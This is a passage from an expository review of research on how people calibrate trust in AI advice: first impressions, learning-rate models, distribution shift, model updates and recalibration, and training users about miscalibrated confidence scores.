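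Random trials are much harder to justify when a mistake harms someone else, as it can when a judge releases a dangerous defendant. Researchers can instead randomize whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation, as in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 1,000 defendants, judges without the AI release 480 who stay out of trouble and 120 who don't. Out of another 1,000, judges with the AI release 510 and 110. Nobody knows how many defendants in either group would have stayed out of trouble if released, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both. Judges with the AI must therefore have wrongly jailed about 30 fewer people. They also wrongly released 10 fewer, so they made about 40 fewer mistakes in all.

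That comparison shows whether the AI helps, but gives only a rough idea of how much weight each score deserves. In the real data, the best rule the researchers found was to follow the AI's recommendations only for defendants with many risk factors. Under that rule, the estimated worst-case error rate was just 0.4 percentage points lower than if judges had never followed the AI.

The easiest remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes, which is a careful form of constructivist coding. Kozodoi and colleagues gave rejected applicants likely outcomes based on existing scores, and checked the results against loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. This cut the typical error in the model's estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The way outcomes are filled in matters, however. When the researchers trained a new model on data that counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, as people do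 when they remember every rejected case as a failure, its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model that ignored rejected applicants. Their own method, which filled in outcomes for only a selected few, reached 0.82.

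## How early successes and failures affect later reliance

If an AI is right 80% of the time, about a third of its users will see it get its first five answers right, and about a quarter will see it get at least two wrong. In the restaurant example, a bad start drove users away, so they missed the outcomes that would have changed their minds. A bad start might also have a lasting effect on people who keep using the AI. To find out, researchers show every participant the same number of right and wrong answers but vary the order between participants.

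*Primacy* means giving extra weight to the earliest experiences, and *recency* means giving extra weight to the latest. None of the AIs in these experiments showed a confidence score for its answers, although one tool showed its confidence about details it had detected in videos. The results therefore concern trust in an AI as a whole, and applying them to how people interpret confidence scores is an extrapolation.

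### Forty insects in two orders

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a label supposedly written by an AI. An entomologist on the team had actually written the labels and marked the parts of each picture that helped to identify the animal. Participants judged whether each label was correct. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

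The analysis covered 111 people. Fifty-five had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about the subject. After every five pictures, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. At the end, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Whether novices saw the wrong labels or the right ones first made no reliable difference to their trust. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't spot its mistakes. Among people who knew insects, those who saw the wrong labels first reported much lower average trust than those who saw the right ones first. The right-first group's trust started high and fell as the mistakes accumulated. The wrong-first group's trust started low and rose only slightly, although the last 19 labels were all correct.

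Participants' comments show that they reacted differently to the same improvement. Of the 27 experienced people who saw the wrong labels first, 8 said their trust had risen, 11 said they distrusted the system regardless, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early misidentifications "were too scandalous".

The average trust ratings exaggerate the lasting effect of the order of right and wrong labels. A running percentage of right labels gives every label equal weight, yet averaged over the eight points when participants rated their trust, it would be 80% if the right labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did.

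The final accuracy estimates are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Among the experienced participants, those who had seen the correct labels first still gave higher estimates. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

### What the learning rules predict

The delta rule gives the most weight to the latest outcomes, so it doesn't predict the insect result. After n trials, the weight left on the starting belief is

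(1 − α)^n

and the weight on the outcome of trial k is α × (1 − α)^(n − k). After 40 trials, someone with a learning rate of 0.03 still gives about 30% of the weight to their starting belief, while someone with a rate of 0.38 gives it almost none. Both rates lie within the ranges that Strickland and colleagues fitted to students whose aid changed without warning.

Slow learning can therefore preserve an expectation that someone had before using the AI, but it can't make the first outcomes count for more than later ones. At a learning rate of 0.03, the first of 40 outcomes has a final weight of 0.9%, and the last has 3%.

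The table shows where four imaginary users would end up after the 40 insect labels. All four start out expecting the system to be right 70% of the time, and they can tell whether each label is correct.

| How the user learns | Final estimate, right labels first | Final estimate, wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, p = 7, q = 3 | 52% | 52% |
| Delta rule, α = 0.03 | 44% | 65% |
| Delta rule, α = 0.38 | 0% | 100% |
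| Delta rule, α drops from 0.1 to 0.01 after ten trials | 73% | 35% |

A user with a constant learning rate ends up with a better opinion of the system that started badly, the opposite of what Nourani and colleagues found. A user who counts successes and failures is unaffected by their order, because the learning rate falls just fast enough to give every outcome equal weight. Only the user whose learning rate starts high and falls more steeply than this shows primacy, giving early outcomes more weight than later ones.

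Differences between the experiments' tasks may explain part of the conflict with recency. Strickland and colleagues had students estimate the aid's chances of being right straight after each outcome, whereas the people judging insects never learned the right answers and rated their trust in the system as a whole.

### Better work from a worse impression

Trust ratings don't show whether people act differently. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) counted mistakes on a task. The researchers gave 114 university students an AI tool for searching 30 cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as using pineapple on no more than three days a week. Four rules involved things the tool recognized well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the ninth was an attention check.

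One version of the list began with the tool's strengths and the other with its weaknesses. Students could answer in any order, but people in a pilot test generally worked from the top.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes. The researchers think that an early run of good results led the other students to rely on the tool even when it was wrong. However, the students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the tool's strengths by more than the other group did. The tool recognized each of its strong items more than 92% of the time.

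Tiredness may explain some of the difference in mistakes, because students who started with the strengths reached the rules that needed the most checking near the end of the roughly hour-long session.

About half of the students could also see explanations, including the tool's confidence that a particular action, object or location appeared in part of a video. The explanations did not reliably reduce mistakes or improve students' estimates of the tool's accuracy. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the study, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a model, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

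### A second chance after a bad session

A first impression might fade if people have a few days between sessions. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches, each for the only one of 12 houses that met a list of requirements. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion and check it against the list before submitting it.

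The system's suggestions were either all right or all wrong within a session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible three-session sequences, such as right, wrong, right. Participants completed a trust questionnaire after every session.

When only one session was good, people who had it first reported higher average trust than people who had it last. When two were good, the order made no detectable difference. As in the insect study, these averages favour early successes because a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one.

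People who had one bad session with the system followed by two good ones trusted it more after each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an early failure if the system seems to be learning.

The first search of the third session is a cleaner test of how the earlier sessions affected reliance, because people chose whether to ask for help before seeing any of that session's advice. The table pools the groups that had the same first two sessions.

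| Advice in sessions one and two | People | Asked the system at the start of session three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 48 | 48% |
| Right, wrong | 50 | 58% |
| Wrong, right | 52 | 65% |
| Right, right | 51 | 75% |

If anything, the more recent session mattered more, but the gap between 58% and 65% could easily be due to chance because the groups were small and their behaviour varied a lot. For example, the 48 people in the first row came from two groups of 24 that had received identical treatment up to that point, yet 33% of one group asked for help, compared with 63% of the other.

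Once people had seen a suggestion, its quality mattered far more than the system's history. In the third session, they submitted between 53% and 93% of the right suggestions, depending on the group and the search, but only 6% to 21% of the wrong ones. Users have less reason to depend on their first impression of an AI when its answers are easy to check.

### Aids that improve or decline

Researchers at Dalhousie University have studied automated aids whose reliability changes gradually. An aid helped participants judge whether an image had more orange or more blue, when the split was only 51% to 49%. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points or fell from 100% to 50%. Either way, it was right 75% of the time overall.

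In the first of these experiments, participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right. Trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid eventually became perfect. In another group, whose aid started at 70% accurate, trust rose over the first four blocks of 50 trials and then levelled off. A poor start may therefore do lasting damage to trust only if the aid is close to useless at the time.

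Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance directly and without feedback. Their 80 participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers calculated how often people switched to the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it.

This share rose by about 2 points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 points per block with the declining one. Neither trend was statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them was. People adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, since the aid's reliability changed by 10 points per block. Their trust ratings showed no statistically reliable change and did not differ between the groups.

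In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran a version of their experiment in which 80 participants learned the right answer after every trial. People whose aid began at 100% accuracy reported more trust than those whose aid began at 50%, and neither group's ratings changed reliably over the six blocks. By the last block, the first group's aid was right only half the time and the second group's aid was always right, so feedback alone did not make trust match the aid's accuracy.

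Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this doesn't prove they noticed those changes in reliability. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time without help and follows the aid in 40% of disagreements, however reliable it has been. If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, they will be right 59% of the time with an aid that is 50% reliable, and 79% of the time with a perfect one.

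Accuracy also changed more steeply in the group that started with the perfect aid. This would happen if these people deferred to the aid more often throughout the experiment, which would mean their early experience had a lasting effect on their reliance.

Everyone in this study had feedback, so a lack of it can't explain why trust failed to follow reliability. Part of the reason may be that the researchers asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system". Someone can consider an aid untrustworthy and still expect its next answer to be right, much like the participant who noticed the insect system's improvement. Strickland and colleagues instead asked people to estimate the chance that the aid would be right next time, and those estimates did follow its recent record.

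### How an early impression can last

People may seem stuck on a first impression because they had a firm expectation before they began, like the counting learner who started with the equivalent of 100 past answers. Researchers who don't know what people expected could mistake this for primacy, but it isn't strictly primacy because the early outcomes get no extra weight.

Such expectations can come from using the same AI for another task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe the experiment they later reanalysed for *The Belief Update Gate*. Participants did three tasks in varying order with one simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

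For every 10 points higher people rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 or 4 points higher. Someone who finished a task expecting 90% accuracy would therefore start the next with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished expecting 30%. The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as rational, but that may be too strict, because an AI's performance on one task can still be weak evidence about its performance on another.

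People may also pay less attention as they go on. In the same experiment, they changed their rating of the AI's accuracy on 36% or 37% of the first three trials of a task, and on about 29% to 33% of later ones. This fits a falling learning rate but doesn't prove that attention fell, because someone who counts outcomes carefully also makes smaller changes over time and may not report the smallest ones.

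When people aren't told the right answers, their first impression of a system can influence how they judge later evidence. Someone who has decided that an insect classifier is bad may mistake its correct but unfamiliar labels for more errors. This could explain the five people whose trust fell while the system improved, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Finally, people can stop asking for advice. Among those who received wrong housing advice in all three sessions, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last. They were right to lose interest, but most would have missed any later improvement in the system, which is another example of the hot stove effect.

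A confidence score might increase or decrease how much an early mistake reduces later reliance. If an AI is wrong at 55% confidence, a user who takes the score at face value has little reason to be surprised. If it is wrong at 95%, the prediction error is 0.95 instead of 0.55, so a user who revises their estimate in proportion to the error (the delta rule) would revise it 1.7 times as much. The experiments on the order of mistakes can't show whether people react differently to low- and high-confidence mistakes, because their AIs gave no confidence scores.

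### Ratings that stay the same

Much of the evidence that first impressions persist comes from ratings that barely changed. Ratings also changed little in the three-task experiment, where about two-thirds stayed the same after an outcome and another 9% changed by less than five points. Biswas and colleagues use the term *belief update gate* for the distinction between whether a rating changes and how much it changes when it does.

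Rounding alone can hide a change in belief. Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 70% of the time, learns at a rate of 0.03 and reports beliefs to the nearest ten points. One wrong answer lowers the belief to 68%, a second to 66% and a third to 64%. The user will report 70%, 70% and 60%, so a steady decline looks like a sudden drop. People may also get tired of moving a slider after every trial.

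Some beliefs may really have stayed the same. People who never changed a rating in 30 trials saw outcomes that were as surprising, given their ratings, as those everyone else saw. At the end of a task, their ratings were on average 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for people who changed at least one rating. They either learned less or reported less of what they learned, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

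Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 models to the sequences of ten ratings that people gave in each task. A model with no learning fitted best in 233 of 656 sequences, or 35.5%. But when the researchers ran the same comparison on simulated users who never updated, it identified the correct model only 60% of the time. Ten trials are too few to say with confidence that a particular person was not learning.

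In the 2024 Dalhousie study, people's use of the aid changed with its reliability while their trust ratings stayed flat. People in the 2025 follow-up may therefore also have learned something that their flat ratings didn't show. The published results of the follow-up include participants' final accuracy but not how often they deferred to the aid, so it's unclear whether the first impression lasted in their decisions or only in their trust ratings.

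## When the same score starts to mean something else

A user may learn that an AI's answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but that experience comes from one version of the AI and one mix of cases. If the developer replaces the model or the mix of cases changes, a 90% score can correspond to a different accuracy. The user's estimate is then wrong, and nothing on the screen shows the change.

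A change in the cases an AI is used on is called *distribution shift*. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several examples from medicine. A hospital may replace its patient record software, a wealthier population may move into the area, or news of a celebrity's rare illness may bring in many more people who worry that they have it. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for spotting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray.

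A score's meaning can change even if the AI computes it as before. Suppose a program for classifying skin photographs is calibrated at a specialist clinic where half the lesions are malignant. A general practice where only one lesion in five is malignant then starts using it. Malignant lesions look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones.

At the clinic, "malignant, 90%" means odds of 9 to 1 that the lesion is malignant. At the practice, harmless lesions outnumber malignant ones by 4 to 1, so the odds fall to a quarter of that, 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The odds for "harmless, 90%" rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%. A single correction for all the program's answers would not work, because in the linear-in-log-odds model that Li and Steyvers used, the user should lower the intercept by 1.39 for "malignant" and raise it by 1.39 for "harmless".

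### The cost of an old lesson

Suppose the answers an AI gives with 90% confidence used to be right 90% of the time, but after an unannounced update they are right 70% of the time. The user is right on 80% of such cases without help, and always finds out the correct answer afterward. So the user should have followed these answers before the update, and should now rely on their own judgment instead.

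Under the delta rule with learning rate α, the user's average estimate n answers after the update is

0.70 + 0.20 × (1 − α)^n

The average estimate reaches 80% when (1 − α)^n is one half. A user who counts right and wrong answers reaches 80% only after seeing as many answers since the update as before it. The table shows how many answers scored 90% each kind of user accepts before the average estimate falls to 80%, how many of those are wrong, and how many more mistakes the user makes than they would have made alone.

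| How the user learns | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, α = 0.35 | 2 | about 1 | under 1 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.03 | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| Counting, 100 answers before the update | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Counting, 500 answers before the update | 500 | 150 | 50 |

Long experience makes it harder for the user who counts to adjust after the update. The fast learner's behavior again varies much more than the averages show. With a learning rate of 0.35, this user would have overruled about a fifth of the AI's 90% answers before the update, when the AI deserved to be followed. After the update, the user would still accept roughly two in five, because a few right answers in a row would repeatedly restore their trust.

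If the AI's scores are spread evenly over ten levels, a user has to see about 230 answers to get 23 at 90%. A user who assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the score can learn faster, because mistakes at other scores also help them judge answers at 90%. But if the update changed the meaning of only the highest scores, this user would wrongly lower their expectations for the other scores too.

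A decline in accuracy should be easier to notice than an improvement, since a wrong answer at 90% confidence is more surprising than a right one. Biswas and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to change their rating of an AI after it had been wrong than after it had been right, even after allowing for how far each outcome was from the rating. An improvement is also harder to notice if users have stopped following the AI and see outcomes only for advice they follow.

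### Ships and an aid that changed without warning

The best evidence on how people adjust to a change comes from the ship experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed. These experiments concern an aid's overall reliability, not confidence scores, so the students were like users who see only one score.

For each ship, a student chose one of six types, rated their confidence in that choice, and accepted or rejected the aid's recommendation before estimating its reliability. The researchers left out 20 of the 260 students because they seemed not to be engaging with these estimates, which left 240 in eight groups:

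- In the first experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another over the first 40 ships. It was then right 75% of the time for both groups over the next 80.
- In the second, one group's aid alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting high, and another group's did the same starting low. A third group's aid stayed at 75% for all 160 ships.
- In the third, the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, fell to 30%, 50% or 70% for the next 40, depending on the group, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

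*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which an aid's reliability alternated or fell. Students' estimates moved toward the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. A period of poor advice kept their estimates lower even after the aid had recovered. Students sensibly used the aid more when they thought it more reliable than their own classifications. After a bad period, however, their use of the aid and their estimates of its reliability diverged, so people may not return to an AI as soon as they think better of it.

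Counting predicts a much longer lag than a delta rule. The table shows both predictions for the aid that fell to 30%. The delta-rule column uses the average starting estimate (84%) and slow learning rate (0.04) that Strickland and colleagues fitted to that group. The counting column uses only the outcomes the students saw.

| Ships seen | Aid's accuracy over the latest 40 | Delta rule, α = 0.04 | Counting |
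|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 80 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 120 | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| 160 | 90% | 88% | 75% |

After 80 ships with a good aid, the counter still underrates it by 15 points.

### Two speeds of learning

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models, including counting, the ordinary delta rule and a model with no learning. In three others, people recall particular past experiences instead of keeping a running estimate. In another, people keep their estimate until the evidence suggests it is "broken", then start afresh from the point where they think the aid changed. The two-speed delta rule, which Strickland and colleagues call a two-kernel delta rule, did best overall.

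A person who follows this rule normally reports the slow estimate. If the fast estimate differs from it by more than a threshold, they take this as a sign that the aid has changed and report the fast one. In most groups, the average threshold was close to 30 points. The table shows the rule for a user who starts with both estimates at 90%, with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points.

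| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate the user reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Wrong | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One mistake barely changes the reported estimate, but a second in a row more than halves it. A correct answer then restores most of the user's confidence. The slow estimate retains what the user has learned over many cases, while the fast one lets the user react within a few cases if the aid really has changed.

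The students reacted strongly to the latest result and also followed the aid's reliability gradually over dozens of ships. The ordinary delta rule couldn't reproduce both patterns, because a learning rate high enough to match the first discounted older results too quickly to match the second. Counting, which weights all outcomes equally, couldn't reproduce the first pattern.

That reaction did not help in these experiments. The researchers had fixed the number of mistakes in each block of eight or ten ships, so a mistake made another one in the same block slightly less likely. Outside the laboratory, a string of mistakes can be a sign that conditions have changed, in which case reacting makes sense.

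The two-speed rule describes the groups better than it describes individual students. Of the students, 83% had a clear best-fitting model, and among these the two-speed rule fitted best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group. Strickland and colleagues report that the share best described as not learning ranged from 7% to 47%, although their breakdown by group includes a lower figure of 4%.

That 4% comes from the group whose aid fell from 90% to 30%. The figure was 26% where the aid fell to 50% and 47% where it fell only to 70%. The groups had only about 30 students each, but the pattern suggests that many apparent non-learners would have adjusted to a bigger change. Some students may not have been trying to learn. Others may have started near 90%, as the instructions suggested, and seen too little reason to adjust. An AI user could easily see too little reason to adjust when answers scored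 at 90% start being right only 70% of the time.

### A better AI and a worse team

An update can harm users even if it makes the AI more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who has learned over a year to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, the group for which the doctor trusts it.

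The researchers tested this with online workers, who labelled boxes as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. Marvin gave no confidence score. The researchers set the right labels at random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, but they could learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right label but neither earned nor lost them money. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average.

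Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a *compatible* update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an update that fixed some errors but introduced new ones. The compatible update improved the team's results. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

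The payments show why. A worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would accept only the 80% of its answers that were right and earn an average of 3.2 cents per round. After a compatible update, the same habits would still earn 3.2 cents, and learning the smaller set of errors would raise this to 3.4. But if all of the new Marvin's errors fell on boxes where the worker had learned to trust it, a worker with the old habits would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in 100 rounds, earning 260 − 240 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per round. Each of these rounds would earn 3 cents less than before the update. Once the worker learned the new errors, the better AI would add at most 0.2 cents per round, so making up for one round with the old habits would take at least 15 rounds. The loss would be smaller if mistakes cost less.

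Incompatible updates seem to be common. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict repeat offending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. More data raised the AUC in all six comparisons, but the updated models were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the original ones had got right.

### Whether people notice

People adjust sooner if they know that something has changed, but they may not be able to tell when it has. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify American Civil War portraits with the help of face recognition. In each of eight trials, participants saw a portrait and a list of possible matches, each with a confidence score for how similar the two faces were. The system used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, chosen at random, without showing participants which. After each trial, participants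 judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

The two models used the confidence scale very differently. Both lists included only faces that scored above 50%, but the old model's lists averaged 378 faces and the new model's averaged 20. The new model also ranked the true matches much higher. Yet participants' judgements were right only 48.87% of the time.

Participants reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not. By the d′ measure, they could not detect changes.

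Participants had a better chance of noticing a change than most users do, because the researchers asked about one after every trial and displayed the number of results from both trials side by side. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each model had seemed to them, and differences in speed and in the number of results had no reliable effect. But each trial usually had a new portrait, so a long list or a poor match could have come from the portrait rather than the model. A user of a confidence score has a similar problem, because one wrong answer at 90% looks the same whether it is bad luck or the first sign that the score now means something else.

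Changes that people do notice may affect their feelings more than their decisions. In the experiments in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), changes in an AI's explanations after an update didn't affect how readily people took its advice, but could affect how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were with it.

Hatherley argues that updates create a distinct problem, which he calls *update opacity*, where users can't understand how or why an update has changed the AI's behaviour. A doctor may enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, since even extra training data can make a model worse. Copies of one system can also come to behave differently if hospitals update them separately, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may need to learn two meanings for the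 same score.

Someone who follows a well-calibrated score and has no opinion of their own may not need to know why an AI changed, as long as they know how reliable it is now. An expert who has to weigh the AI against their own judgement has more reason to know, because the AI's overall accuracy may not reflect how reliable it is for the patient at hand.

### Updates that preserve what users know

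Developers can train a new model to avoid new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right)

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible with the old one. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy much more.

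With this method, what users have learned about which cases the AI gets right stays true after an update, but what they have learned about its scores may not. Suppose a new model gets every case the old model got right and fixes a few mistakes, but reports 90% confidence on answers that used to get 70%. It is perfectly compatible by Bansal and colleagues' measure, which depends only on whether answers are right, but a user who has learned to follow only the 90% answers will follow many that are less likely to be right.

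### Announcing the change

Announcing an update lets users deliberately give their past experience less weight. The counting user in the earlier example needed 100 new answers to overcome 100 old ones. If a notice led that user to treat the 100 old answers as only 10, the user would adjust after 10 new answers and accept about 3 wrong ones instead of 30. But if the update hadn't changed the score's meaning, the user would have discounted useful experience.

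Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that telling users about every change to an AI system would overload them, but telling them about none would undermine their reasons for relying on it. They propose thresholds so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how they should use the system. They say recalibration and interface changes can both leave a user's understanding out of date, and note that many such updates don't trigger a new assessment under the European Union's AI Act. The proposal is theoretical, and setting the thresholds would require knowing which changes matter to users.

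The content of a notice also matters. In an experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent in a simple game, and the system replaced the agent with one that better matched their corrections. The replacement often helped, but not always. Three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where the participant had made the corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. A fourth group only read that the agent had been updated and could not choose which agent to keep.

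When the new agent was worse overall, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, even though everyone had read that updates could do harm. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so their satisfaction didn't show which demonstration was more useful.

The agents showed no confidence scores, but a similar notice for an AI that does could display the cases where the old and new versions' scores differ most, along with the right answers. However, the researchers needed a reliable way to evaluate both agents to choose the most revealing board, and a developer whose AI is being used on new kinds of cases may not have one.

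### Recalibrating the score

A developer can also adjust the score after each update so that predictions scored 90% are still correct 90% of the time. Users who take the number at face value have nothing to relearn. The general practice in the skin example could do this without retraining the program. If the practice knows that one lesion in five is malignant, it can divide the program's odds of malignancy by four and display the result.

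Developers are often better placed than users to detect that what a score means has changed. Telling 70% accuracy from 90% takes about 21 answers, by the same rule of thumb that gives 11 for telling 60% from 90%. A user who sees one answer a day with a 90% score would need three weeks to collect that many. A developer who receives outcomes from 100 such users would have enough within a day, if the outcomes arrive promptly and include cases where users didn't follow the AI.

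Restoring calibration can mislead people who have learned to correct for a bad scale. The invented AI B was right 90% of the time when it showed 99%, and 60% of the time when it showed 90%. A user who is right 70% of the time alone has learned to overrule B's 90% answers. If the developer recalibrates B, the answers that used to show 99% now show 90%. A user who keeps overruling "90%" answers will get 70 of every 100 such cases right instead of 90. So the developer needs to announce the fix too, or keep the old, inaccurate scale for existing users.

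No experiment seems to have tested whether people do better when a developer recalibrates a score after a shift. The calculation above suggests that the benefit depends on what users believed beforehand. The experiments on changing aids can't show whether recalibration helps because their aids had no scores.

A recalibrated score may also be right on average but wrong for unfamiliar cases. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) makes a similar point about accuracy figures, which can be unreliable when they come from one dataset and the AI is then used on cases unlike those it was trained on. *You'd Better Stop!*, by Chiang and Yin (2021), is about how people rely on models under *covariate shift*, a form of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer doesn't. Even though that relation stays the same, a model that approximates it well for the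 old mix may approximate it poorly for the new one.

For such cases, a warning beside the individual prediction may help more than a new scale. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which people adjusted a model's predictions. A warning that a case had unusual feature values brought people's answers 35% closer, on average, to the best possible prediction. An endorsement of ordinary cases brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. Because these alerts depend on the system detecting that a case is unusual, they would not catch the skin program's problem, where every photograph looks familiar and only the proportion of malignant lesions has changed.

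## Training people before they use the AI

A developer can tell users in one sentence whether an AI's scores run too high or too low. If an AI is right 70% of the time and its scores are 10 points too high, users would need to see about 84 outcomes to detect the gap themselves, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Training can also show people rare mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, about 60% of users will see no mistakes in its first ten answers. A trainer can instead choose ten cases that include several.

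### Warning people that the scores are off

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared practice with and without this kind of help. A later version, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, is the study that combined three kinds of information.

Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer with a percentage confidence score, and then gave a final answer. People were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. The researchers call the 70% version well calibrated because its average score matched its accuracy, which is a looser standard than requiring a match at every score. Everyone judged ten practice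 photos, answered a survey, and then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

In the first experiment, the 126 participants got no feedback during practice either. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. Most thought the scores were about right, and the three groups trusted their AIs about equally.

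These participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and anyone who mistook agreement for accuracy would probably have judged all three AIs overconfident. Most seem to have believed the scores.

In the second experiment, another 126 people received training during the ten practice photos. Before starting, they read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example. After each photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

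Now 32 of 42 people recognized the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 recognized the overconfident one. They had already read the correct answer on the screen, so these results are less impressive than they look, and about a quarter still gave a different answer.

The table shows what people did on the 30 later photos. *Misuse* means following wrong advice and *disuse* means rejecting correct advice. The rates are most useful for comparing groups.

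| AI's average score | Practice | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No feedback | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Training | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | No feedback | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | Training | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
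| 80% (too high) | No feedback | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Training | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's scores were off by 10 points in either direction, people's accuracy was about 5 points lower, or one or two photos out of 30. Training didn't make up for this. People who knew that their AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who knew that their AI was underconfident behaved almost the same as those who didn't, although they had good reason to follow it more.

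### Why the warning didn't help

Training lowered people's trust in the miscalibrated AIs' scores, which was reasonable. But it also lowered their trust in those AIs' predictions, even though all three AIs were equally accurate and the trained participants had just seen how accurate theirs was. On the questionnaire, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without training and 4.4 with it. For the underconfident AI, it was 5.0 without training and 4.4 with it. For the well-calibrated AI, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

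Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI somewhat as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

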